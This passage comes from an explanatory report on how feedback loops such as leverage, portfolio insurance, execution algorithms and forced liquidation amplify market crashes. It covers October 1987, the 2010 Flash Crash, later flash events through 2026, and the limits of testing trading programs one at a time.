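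*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) used a simulation to examine how this depends on the strength of the price's pull towards fundamental value. It measures fat tails by an exponent α. The chance of a price change larger than x shrinks roughly in proportion to x^(−α), so extreme changes are more common when α is low. With the weakest pull, α fell from 6.5 without leverage to 3.3 at a middle level and 2.3 at the highest. A change twice as large is about 90 times rarer when α is 6.5, but only about five times rarer when it is 2.3. With a pull twice as strong, the middle level of leverage made little difference (α fell from 8.4 to 7.6), although the highest still brought it down to 1.7. Leverage had almost no effect on clustered volatility, the tendency of large price changes to follow one another, which increased when the pull weakened. The 2009 paper's title may therefore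 overstate leverage's role.

Market makers also borrow, which links forced selling to the supply of bids. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* models how the ease of trading an asset and the ease of borrowing to hold it affect each other. In an example from their slides, *Market & Funding Liquidity*, a trader buys a $100 share with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of their own, called the margin.

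Imagine a market maker with $1,000 that holds 100 shares on these terms. If the price falls by $1, it loses $100, and the remaining $900 covers the margin on only 90 shares, so it has to sell ten. If its lender now considers the shares riskier and raises the margin to $15, the $900 covers only 60 shares, and it has to sell another 30. Falling prices reduce what traders can hold by causing losses and making lenders stricter, and each sale causes further losses and even stricter lending. The market maker also can't keep as many bids in the order book, so k rises as well.

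In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, liquidity can therefore disappear suddenly even though most falls before then have been mild.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The best-documented historical case is portfolio insurance, a strategy that many US pension funds used in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. It imitated a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Economists had worked out that an investor could get nearly the same protection by selling shares gradually as the market fell.

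The amount to sell depends on the option's delta, the change in its value when the share price rises by $1. Delta lies between −1 and 0, and gets closer to −1 as the price falls. A fund that wants protection for 100 shares keeps 100 × (1 + delta) of them and holds the rest of its money in cash. If delta is −0.3 at a price of $100 and −0.5 at $90, the fund owns 70 shares at $100 and must sell 20 of them by the time the price reaches $90. When the price rises again, it buys them back. Danielsson and Shin call this a "sell cheap, buy dear" strategy. It is still reasonable for a fund that values protection, as long as the fund can find buyers as the price falls.

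Assets under portfolio insurance grew from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion in two years, according to Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987). The $60 billion was only 2% of the value of all US shares. In the stop-loss model, this growth corresponds to quadrupling N while keeping the rule the same.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, reconstructed what happened next from individual trades. On Wednesday 14 October the government announced an unexpectedly large trade deficit, and members of Congress proposed to end tax benefits for company takeovers. Share prices fell by about 10% in three days. Insurers following a typical model would have sold more than 20% of their portfolios after such a fall, at least $12 billion in total, but by Friday evening they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend an adviser told one client to sell 70%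 of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that more sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price.

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%. Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. They sold $4 billion worth that day, over 40% of the trading in the main index future excluding market makers' own trades. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall between the two markets. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares directly.

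After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system discouraged the arbitrageurs, who had been among the main buyers of futures. Futures became much cheaper than the shares behind them, and their low prices deterred potential share buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points, more than half of the day's fall, in the last 75 minutes. The exchange's official market makers bought about $486 million of shares during the day, which was very small compared with the almost $21 billion of sales. In a sample of 50 large companies, 30% of these market makers sold more than they bought.

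The task force wrote that an "illusion of liquidity" had led investors to choose portfolio insurance. One insurer could reasonably expect to find buyers, but all of them together could not. Tuesday's events support this account. The futures exchange suspended trading at about 12:15 p.m., which kept most of the insurers from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the pause also removed the alarming sight of very cheap futures, so the insurers' absence may not fully explain the rebound.

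### How much of the crash did the insurers cause?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reached a different conclusion about the same week. In its *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), CFTC staff rejected what they called the "cascade theory" and instead blamed a massive change in investors' perceptions. The insurers sold futures steadily on Monday, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls. This timing counts against the simplest version of the feedback, in which each fall leads directly to the next sale. It counts less against versions in which other traders sold because they expected the insurers to sell, or in which buyers had withdrawn.

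The staff also pointed out that prices did not recover. Prices should rise again after forced selling ends if investors still think shares are worth the same. A week after the crash, however, the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close of 1,738. The task force reports that the Dow later settled between 1,900 and 2,000, so roughly a quarter of the fall since the previous Wednesday was temporary. The rest could reflect a lasting change in what investors thought shares were worth, including a correction of prices that had been too high.

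Portfolio insurance was significant only in the United States, yet prices fell all over the world, as McGraw Hill's teaching text *Two mysterious crashes* observes. In October 1987 share indices, measured in US dollars, lost 45.8% in Hong Kong and 44.9% in Australia. Meltzer (1988) noted that the decline in New York was among the smallest anywhere. American portfolio insurers could have started a fall that spread abroad, since foreign markets tended to follow the US market, but it's hard to see why they would do the most damage where they did not trade. Something else must have contributed, perhaps shared news, fear or local forms of forced selling.

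Many economists also thought the insurers' sales were too small to have caused the crash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, whose firm had invented portfolio insurance, wrote in 1988 that the sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of the market. Studies of individual companies suggested that selling 1% of a company's shares would lower their price by at most about 1%. Kyle and Obizhaeva count $13.75 billion of insurers' sales over four days and calculate that, on this conventional view, prices should have dropped by 0.63%, whereas they dropped by 32%.

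Kyle and Obizhaeva think the conventional estimate is wrong because it measures time by the clock rather than by the pace of trading. Large independent decisions to buy or sell arrive about 225 times as often in the whole stock market as in the market for a typical share. By their reasoning, selling 5% of one day's volume in the whole market is like selling 5% of a single share's daily volume every day for 225 days. They estimated the impact of sales from about 400,000 orders for individual US shares, placed between 2001 and 2005, and scaled it up to match the pace of the whole market. By their formula, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by 16.8%, about half of the total fall. With other measurements of past trading and volatility, the estimate goes down to 11.9%.

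This is the best quantitative case against the insurers, but it extrapolates a long way, from single shares in the 2000s to the whole market in 1987. The formula predicts that forced selling in October 1929 would cause a 46% fall, but the actual fall was 25%. Kyle had also worked for the Brady task force, though the paper's calculations use published figures that anyone can check.

The disagreement is largely about k, and therefore about the feedback gain. The insurers' formulas required them to sell at least $1.2 billion for each 1% fall. On the conventional view, sales of that size lower the market by about 0.05%, which makes the gain 0.05 and the feedback negligible. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimate that they lower it by roughly 1.5%, which puts the gain well above 1. The insurers actually sold much less, about $0.43 billion for each 1% of the fall. The CFTC staff found that many had abandoned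 their plans or sold less than the plans required. On Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate, the actual sales put the gain near 0.5, which would still have doubled a decline that started for other reasons.

Leland later helped to explain how small sales could have large effects. *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models investors who learn from prices. Like the traders who saw the pension fund's sale, these investors can't tell why others are selling, so a fall in price makes them less willing to buy, even if the sellers are only following a formula. This makes the market much less liquid than in traditional models, and a crash can happen with relatively little portfolio insurance. The model could also help to explain why prices stayed low after the crash, if investors treated the crash itself as information.

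Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, surveyed investors immediately after the 1987 crash. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the few days before it. Shiller (1988) argues in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* that these thoughts of 1929 made people unusually ready to sell when prices fell. He also doubts that the invention of portfolio insurance changed much, because some of the funds that used it would probably have sold anyway.

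His survey suggests that the chain of sellers extended beyond funds with portfolio insurance. Only 5.5% of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2% had some kind of stop-loss policy, as did 10.1% of wealthy individuals. The economist Fischer Black likewise noticed that the very large sellers of 19 October all seemed to be following strategies that meant selling after a fall. They included mutual funds, which had to sell because their customers were withdrawing money.

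## What happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow was about 9% below its previous close. Very fast, deep price falls that largely reverse within minutes or hours are now called flash crashes, after this event. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the US share-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

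The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 index of 500 large US companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. All E-mini trading takes place on a single electronic exchange, so investigators could examine every trade. SPY is an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the same index, and its own shares trade on a stock exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of the E-mini and SPY close together.

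### From 2:32 to 3:08

Investors were already nervous that day because of the debt crisis in Greece. By 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the bids waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against further falls. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* says Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale of similar size before, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms based on price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

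High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, and by 2:41 they had bought about 3,300 contracts more than they had sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The algorithm was also still selling, and the E-mini fell by about 3% in those few minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold SPY or the shares in the index, so the fall spread to the stock market.

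Buyers who wanted to keep the contracts were now scarce, and high-frequency traders traded mostly with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the regulators called this rapid passing back and forth a "hot potato" effect.

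By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The mutual fund company's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts since 2:32, an average of over 2,500 a minute. At that pace it could have used up the remaining bids in less than half a minute.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. A rule called Stop Logic triggers this pause when waiting stop-loss orders would move the price by more than six index points, about half a percent. Traders can send, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stopped falling and soon began to rise. It kept rising even though the algorithm went on selling until about 2:51, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

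The pause gave buyers time to send new bids, which probably helped to end the fall. But it was the only pause that day, so the evidence can't rule out that the low price would have attracted the same buyers a few seconds later without it.

### Shares for a cent

Many individual shares and funds reached their lowest prices after the futures had started to recover. Market-making firms program their systems to stop trading shares if prices move by more than a set amount, so that a person can check whether the data are wrong or the losses too large. Many of these systems stopped at about 2:45. Some firms soon returned with wider spreads or smaller orders, while others stayed out of the market.

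This left some order books with little except stub quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at absurd prices that nobody is expected to accept. Market makers used them to meet their duty to offer both to buy and to sell at all times. A market maker who didn't want to trade could bid one cent for a share and offer to sell it for $100,000.

Anyone with a stop-loss order was at risk on 6 May, because these orders typically sell at the highest available bid, which was sometimes one cent. Similarly, a few buyers paid $100,000 for a share.

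Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and many of the orders came from private investors. After the close, the stock exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel these trades, but an investor who sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes, however, changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

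Exchange-traded funds were hit hardest. In a preliminary count by SEC and CFTC (2010) staff, these funds made up 227 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades, though only about a tenth of all listed securities. Only 12 companies in the S&P 500 were affected. A likely reason is that market makers value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds and limit their own risk by trading those shares. They could do neither when the share prices looked wrong.

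### What would isolated tests have shown?

A test of the mutual fund company's algorithm on trading records from the three days before the crash would have looked reassuring. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. On the first three days, traders exchanged about 5,900 contracts a minute during the main session. At nine percent of that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute, steadily, for two hours and twenty minutes.

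The other types of agent would probably have passed their tests as well.

| Agent | What an isolated test would show | What the test would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trader | It trades constantly and quickly sells what it buys | Other fast traders want to sell the same contracts at the same moment |
| Arbitrageur | It buys cheap futures and sells dearer shares at little risk | All arbitrageurs' sales together push share prices down |
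| Market maker in shares | It stops when prices look wrong and so avoids a loss | Its competitors stop too, and the order book empties |
| Stop-loss order | It sells close to the price the investor chose | The bids near that price may have gone |

On 6 May the automated traders mostly did what their owners had designed them to do. Even the mutual fund company's algorithm followed its instructions, although a sensible reviewer might have objected to the missing price limit without running any test. Its selling speed was harder to foresee because it depended on how other traders responded to its sales.

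### The loop between volume and selling speed

A small model shows how the loop works. Suppose that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own. The algorithm also sells some, and each contract that it sells changes hands m times within the minute. If m is 1, the first buyer keeps the contract. If m is 9, fast traders pass it on eight more times. When the volume in one minute is V, the algorithm sells 0.09V in the next minute, and the volume in that minute is

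V′ = 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V

The volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09m) if 0.09m is below 1. The stop-loss model has the same kind of threshold, but the feedback there is in price rather than volume.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Volume per minute once settled | Algorithm's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 | 47 minutes |
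| 9 | 52,632 | 4,737 | 20 minutes |

If m is above about 11, the volume never settles, and the algorithm sells faster every minute until it has nothing left.

If the algorithm were tested alone on a record of 10,000 contracts traded a minute, it would sell 900 a minute and finish in 83 minutes. If the fast traders were tested alone, they would pass contracts among themselves, but the extra volume would not cause anyone to sell more. Selling accelerates only when both are in the same market, because the algorithm's sales give the fast traders contracts to pass on, and the volume from their trades makes the algorithm sell more.

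The sale in the last row takes as long as the real one, but this doesn't mean that contracts changed hands nine times. Trading also increased for other reasons. As prices fell, high-frequency traders exchanged nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total, their usual share. Everyone was trading more, including arbitrageurs and frightened investors.

The timing also limits what the loop can explain. The 14-second burst of trading ended just before the pause, and the algorithm reacted to the previous minute's volume, so most of the extra sales the burst caused would have come after the price stopped falling. Earlier volume did speed up the algorithm during the fall, but how much of that volume came from contracts it had sold changing hands again can't be determined from the published totals.

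### How much did the sell program matter?

The main accounts largely agree on the sequence of events and on how fragile the market already was at 2:32. The quick recovery makes it hard to blame the whole fall on bad news about companies. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". The dispute is about how much each participant contributed, and the mutual fund company's role drew an objection within a day.

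CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group added that other traders did not know the total size of the order, and that the seller was legitimately hedging a $75 billion portfolio.

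These figures are compatible with the official report. If the company sold 35,000 contracts before the low, it sold the other 40,000 afterwards. Its share of sales could drop below 5% because the algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so it lagged when trading sped up.

But a share of volume is a poor measure of pressure on the price. High-frequency traders sold many contracts and bought nearly as many, whereas the mutual fund company only sold. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out the investors who built up a large position over the day. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The company itself sold about 35,000, so without its sales the two sides would have been nearly equal. Other investors might have traded differently if the company had stayed away, but this comparison still makes the sale look much more important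 than 5% or 1.3% does.

The same algorithm was selling at 2:44, as the price fell, and at 2:48, as it recovered, which is harder to reconcile with one big seller simply pushing the price down. The difference was in the order book, which was almost empty before the pause and refilled after it.

Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, which attributed about half of the 1987 crash to portfolio insurers, predicts a fall of only about 0.6% from a sale of this size, but the E-mini fell by more than 5%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the unusually fast selling explains the larger fall. The company's earlier, slower sale did not lead to a crash, which fits this explanation, although the market was also calmer then.

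Nanex, a market data company, argued that the selling algorithm only placed offers in the order book and waited for buyers, never accepting existing bids. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that about half of its orders were limit orders, which set a lowest acceptable price, and half were market orders, which accept the best available bid. Nanex's description therefore can't be right for the whole sale.

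CME Group also defended the futures market as a whole, concluding in its own analysis that futures had moderated the fall. It compared how far the prices of the E-mini and SPY moved within each minute, and found that at the height of the crisis the E-mini's range was as little as a fifth of SPY's. But the comparison most favours futures between about 2:45 and 2:50, just after trading in the E-mini, but not SPY, had paused, so it is weak evidence about how the fall began.

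When Sarao was charged five years later, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that futures did not cause the crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which describes two liquidity crises and places the first in E-mini futures.

### Did high-frequency traders behave differently?

Kirilenko and colleagues first identified accounts that, from 3 to 5 May, bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They called the 16 most active accounts high-frequency traders and the nearly 200 others market makers. Then they measured how each group's holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, and tested whether this relationship differed on 6 May.

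The high-frequency traders showed no significant change in behaviour while the price was falling, but the market makers' behaviour did change significantly. The 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than about 1,500. Both groups bought as the price began to fall, but together they could hold only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale.

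High-frequency traders can do harm even when they behave as usual. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34% of the sales that took bids from the order book. Their share rose to 55% just before the best bid ran out and the price dropped, then fell to 15% immediately afterwards, at the new price. They were skilled at selling just before other traders had to accept less, and the pattern was similar on 6 May. On a calm day, new bids soon replace the ones they take. When the order book is nearly empty, the same selling helps push the price down to the next bid, which may be much lower.

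In an earlier version of the paper, from 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues stated the conclusion more sharply, writing that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published version emphasises that the traders' behaviour did not change. Both statements can be true, and together they describe emergent behaviour well. A firm could have watched its program trade normally for three days and learned little about what the same program would contribute to on the fourth.

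The study's statistical tests could have missed a modest change in behaviour because the fall lasted only about 800 seconds. Its records contain only completed trades, so the researchers could not see anyone cancelling bids. The paper is also not an independent check on the official report, because the CFTC and SEC staff based part of their account of the E-mini on a preliminary version of the same analysis, and several of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC.

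### Broken links between markets

Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers a different explanation. The same US shares trade on about a dozen exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally connect a seller on one exchange with buyers on all the others. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that trading between venues broke down and left sellers with only the buyers in their own market.

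Yueshen reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same share started to differ between exchanges just before the crash. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Later, the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY. When the price gap between them was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a very large gap for two products that follow the same index.

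The mutual fund company was selling in the cheaper market throughout this time. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, roughly 2% to 6% of the sale's value. In this account, the company looks more like a victim of the crash than its cause.

This can be reconciled with the official report, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall by buying futures and selling shares. They may have carried the selling into the stock market for several minutes, then withdrawn when they could no longer trust the prices. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* reports that a study of order-book data found out-of-date SPY prices at the start of the crash, which gives this explanation some support.

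It's harder to show that the broken links caused the fall. When prices move very fast, they differ between exchanges simply because some data arrive late, so the gaps could be an early symptom of the same stress. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Yueshen thinks the gaps could give a few minutes' warning, which they could do without being a cause.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

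In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. On 6 May 2010 Sarao's program kept large sell orders in the book a little above the best offer, and moved them as the price changed so that nobody would buy from them. According to the CFTC, these orders were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up over a fifth of all the offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 and was sentenced in 2020 to one year's home confinement.

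Spoofing works because other traders learn from the order book. A market maker that sees many offers to sell may expect a lower price and reduce its bids. Sarao's orders were in the book for over two hours before the crash, so they could have added to the shortage of bids that afternoon. The 2017 study of high-frequency traders can't test this because its data do not include orders that never traded.

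Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin used more suitable data, the entire order book with changes recorded to the thousandth of a second. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash*, they think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash or that the crash was a foreseeable result of them. They find the data consistent with the official explanation, in which a large and badly executed sale hit an already fragile market. They add that any claim about the causes needs strong disclaimers.

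The circumstances also suggest that Sarao played a small role at most. He switched off the program at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. He may still have contributed, since an action that is usually harmless can matter when the market is already short of bids. His guilty plea doesn't show that he did, because spoofing is illegal whether or not it causes a crash.

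## How often do such events happen, and does automation make them more likely?

Since 2010, prices in several other markets have plunged or jumped and then reversed within minutes. Any count of these events depends on how far and how fast a price has to move to qualify. The individual cases are better documented than their total number, and they began in very different ways.

### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

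US Treasury bonds are loans to the US government that investors trade in one of the world's most liquid markets. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price, so yields fall when prices rise. On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year bonds dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes, then climbed back to 1.99% in the next five.

The main account is *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint staff report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC. An hour before the jump, the government published slightly disappointing retail sales figures, but a surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by only 0.02 percentage points. Traders then reduced their waiting orders, and by the time of the jump the order book held about a fifth of the usual amount of orders.

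Banks widened the gap between their bids and offers, and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. High-frequency traders kept the spread narrow but bid for and offered fewer bonds. They continued to provide liquidity, as their trade association stressed (FIA PTG, 2015), but they also accounted for the largest part of the reduction in the order book. Some of their programs made markets, while others bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, which pushed the price further in each direction.

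Some firms even traded with themselves. A firm may run one program that posts offers and another that buys when the price is rising, and the second can end up accepting the first one's offer. Testing either program alone would not reveal such trades. Self-trades made up 14.9% of trading in ten-year bonds while the price rose, against 5.6% on comparison days. The staff could not tell whether these self-trades contributed to the jump.

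Stop-loss orders played almost no part, and no group of traders changed its holdings much during those 12 minutes, so a chain of forced trades like the one in the stop-loss model can't explain the jump. The price turned around the time several large sell orders became visible on the futures exchange, where traders can see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the book. These orders may have discouraged buyers, but the joint staff report identifies no single cause for the rise or the reversal.

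### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. By 12:20 a.m. it had recovered about three-quarters of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, reconstructed the event in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017).

For the first eight seconds of the fall, traders sold heavily but spreads hardly changed. The futures exchange then paused trading for ten seconds because the price had moved so fast, and spreads on other platforms widened sharply. Nineteen seconds after the pause began, several platforms had no bids left. Some automated market makers use the futures price to set their own prices, so the pause may have led them to withdraw. BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the price fall just before it.

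Banks that have sold currency options often protect themselves much as portfolio insurers did in 1987, by selling more as the price falls. Figures from 12 banks suggest that this hedging, together with customers' stop-loss and similar orders, could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion as sterling fell. Only a little over £2 billion changed hands in ten minutes on the two platforms that BIS studied. The required sales stopped growing at roughly the price where sterling stopped falling, which fits the idea that they drove the fall. But the banks may not have made all of these sales, and this kind of hedging responds to a fall that somebody else has started.

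According to FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, investment banks and other dealers amplified the fall in sterling by leaving the market, but more than a year later nobody knew precisely what had started it. Many firms told BIS that they were content to have left, even though they could have profited by buying at the bottom. By avoiding a risk they did not understand, the firms together removed the bids.

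Bank of England staff also compared trading at different hours over the previous four days. When the price range within a minute grew by a tenth of a cent, the spread widened by about 0.02 cents at night but only 0.003 cents during the day. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a test on daytime records would have greatly understated the risk at midnight.

### European shares, 2 May 2022

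A trading error at Citigroup's London securities firm triggered the fall in European shares on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to an execution algorithm, which was to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. Sweden's main share index dropped by 6.8% within five minutes and Denmark's by 6.7%, while Germany's lost only 1.6%. Prices rebounded within minutes.

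The order had set off 711 alerts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, explains that the alerts appeared in one window that displayed 18 at a time, and that the trader could override most of them without reading them all. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York limited the total value of an order, but the London desk did not. The firm had tested its systems one by one, without following an order through all of them. Isolated tests can therefore miss problems even when one firm owns every part.

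### Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Many crypto traders borrow heavily through futures contracts. When a trader's collateral no longer covers the possible loss, the exchange's software automatically closes (liquidates) the position, at any hour and usually without waiting for the trader to add cash.

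The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions liquidated in 24 hours, belonging to about 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher because some exchanges don't report every liquidation. On Binance, the largest exchange, a digital token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Some traders had used this token as collateral, so its fall on Binance caused further liquidations. Binance later paid about $283 million to compensate customers whose collateral had lost value.

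| Event | Trigger | What made it worse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury bonds, 2014 | None found for the 12-minute jump | Few waiting orders, programs that traded in the direction of the price | Nearly complete in five minutes |
| Sterling, 2016 | Heavy selling of unknown origin | Probably options hedging, stop-loss orders and dealers who left the market | About three-quarters within 13 minutes |
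| European shares, 2022 | One trader's input error | Missing limits and ineffective alerts at Citigroup | Nearly complete within minutes |
| Cryptocurrencies, 2025 | Threat of a tariff | Automatic liquidation of borrowers' positions | Partial over the following days |

### Knight Capital's faulty server

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The case is a useful contrast because the fault lay entirely in Knight's own software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician forgot to install a new program on one of eight servers. The program reused an old setting, which on that server switched on code Knight had stopped using years before. That code sent small orders to fill a customer's larger one, but it could no longer recognise when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending more.

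The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and some prices moved by more than 10%. Testing that server with a single customer order and simulated trades would have revealed the endless stream of orders, because the program could go wrong without any other trader reacting.

Citigroup's error lies between Knight's and the sterling crash. One firm produced the bad order, and better limits would have stopped it, but how far prices fell depended on other traders' bids.

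### Forced selling in 2026

Several large falls in 2026 lasted hours rather than minutes. On 30 January silver lost 26%, its biggest one-day fall on record, after news that Trump would nominate Kevin Warsh to lead the US central bank. Chinese speculators and trend-following funds had bid up metal prices for weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese speculators set the stage for gold and silver crash* (2026).

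Analysts blamed margin calls, algorithmic selling and forced liquidation for the speed of the silver crash, according to *Silver tumbles 30% below $80 after worst-ever sell-off triggered by liquidity wipeout* (Das, 2026). But hedge funds and other large speculators in US futures had already cut their net bets on higher prices to the lowest level in 23 months. If forced selling was important, much of it probably came from other investors.

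Shares fell heavily on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, as investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of AI infrastructure. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 6.4%. Part of the selling came from leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of an index's daily return. A fund with assets A that promises L times the return must trade this amount after the index changes by a fraction r:

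trade = L × (L − 1) × A × r

A fund with $100 million that promises three times an index's return holds $300 million of shares. If the index falls by 5%, the shares are worth $285 million and the fund's assets drop to $85 million. It now needs only $255 million of shares, so it sells $30 million. A fund that promises the opposite of the index's return has an L of −1, and the formula gives 2 × A × r, so it must also sell after a fall.

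The Straits Times' *Wall Street fear gauge soars as ‘steamroller’ shows up* reports that the bank Nomura expected these funds to sell about $47 billion of shares that day. Morgan Stanley later put the figure at $57 billion, the most since its data began in 2007, according to 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026). The funds usually trade near the close and their rule is public, so other investors can calculate the sales in advance. Analysts thought some of these investors had sold early for this reason. This feedback needs neither speed nor learning, and anyone who knows the funds' total assets can estimate its size without a simulation.

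On 25 November the Nasdaq fell by as much as 4.6% before rebounding the same day. International Business Times' *Nasdaq Plunges 4.6% Before Dramatic Rebound* (2026) links the fall to worries about AI, inflation and tariffs. A fast rebound alone is not evidence that automated traders caused the fall, since people can also change their minds within a day.

### Price jumps without news

A few famous crashes can't establish how often markets move by themselves, so researchers have compared thousands of smaller price jumps with the news. In *Stock price jumps*, Joulin and colleagues (2008) matched sudden moves in individual US shares with several news feeds. Neither company news nor market-wide news could explain how often the jumps occurred or how large they were. Unusually large trades did not explain them either. They suggest that most jumps happen when ordinary orders arrive while the order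 book is almost empty.

News feeds are incomplete, and a rumour or private message could move a price without leaving a headline. *Exogenous and endogenous price jumps belong to different dynamical classes* (Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2022) partly addresses this problem, using five years of order-book data for 300 shares. After news, prices became volatile abruptly and then calmed down. Around jumps without news, volatility built up faster and faster beforehand and took longer to fade. If the jumps without news were simply reactions to headlines the feed had missed, both kinds should look alike.

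Share prices made large moves without important news before trading was automated. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, looked up newspaper reports for the 50 largest daily moves in US share prices since the Second World War and found no important news for many of them.

### How much trading does trading cause?

Another way to study this is to measure how much market activity earlier activity sets off. Researchers use a Hawkes process, a model first applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, an event might be any change in the midpoint price. The expected number of events per second at time t is

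λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

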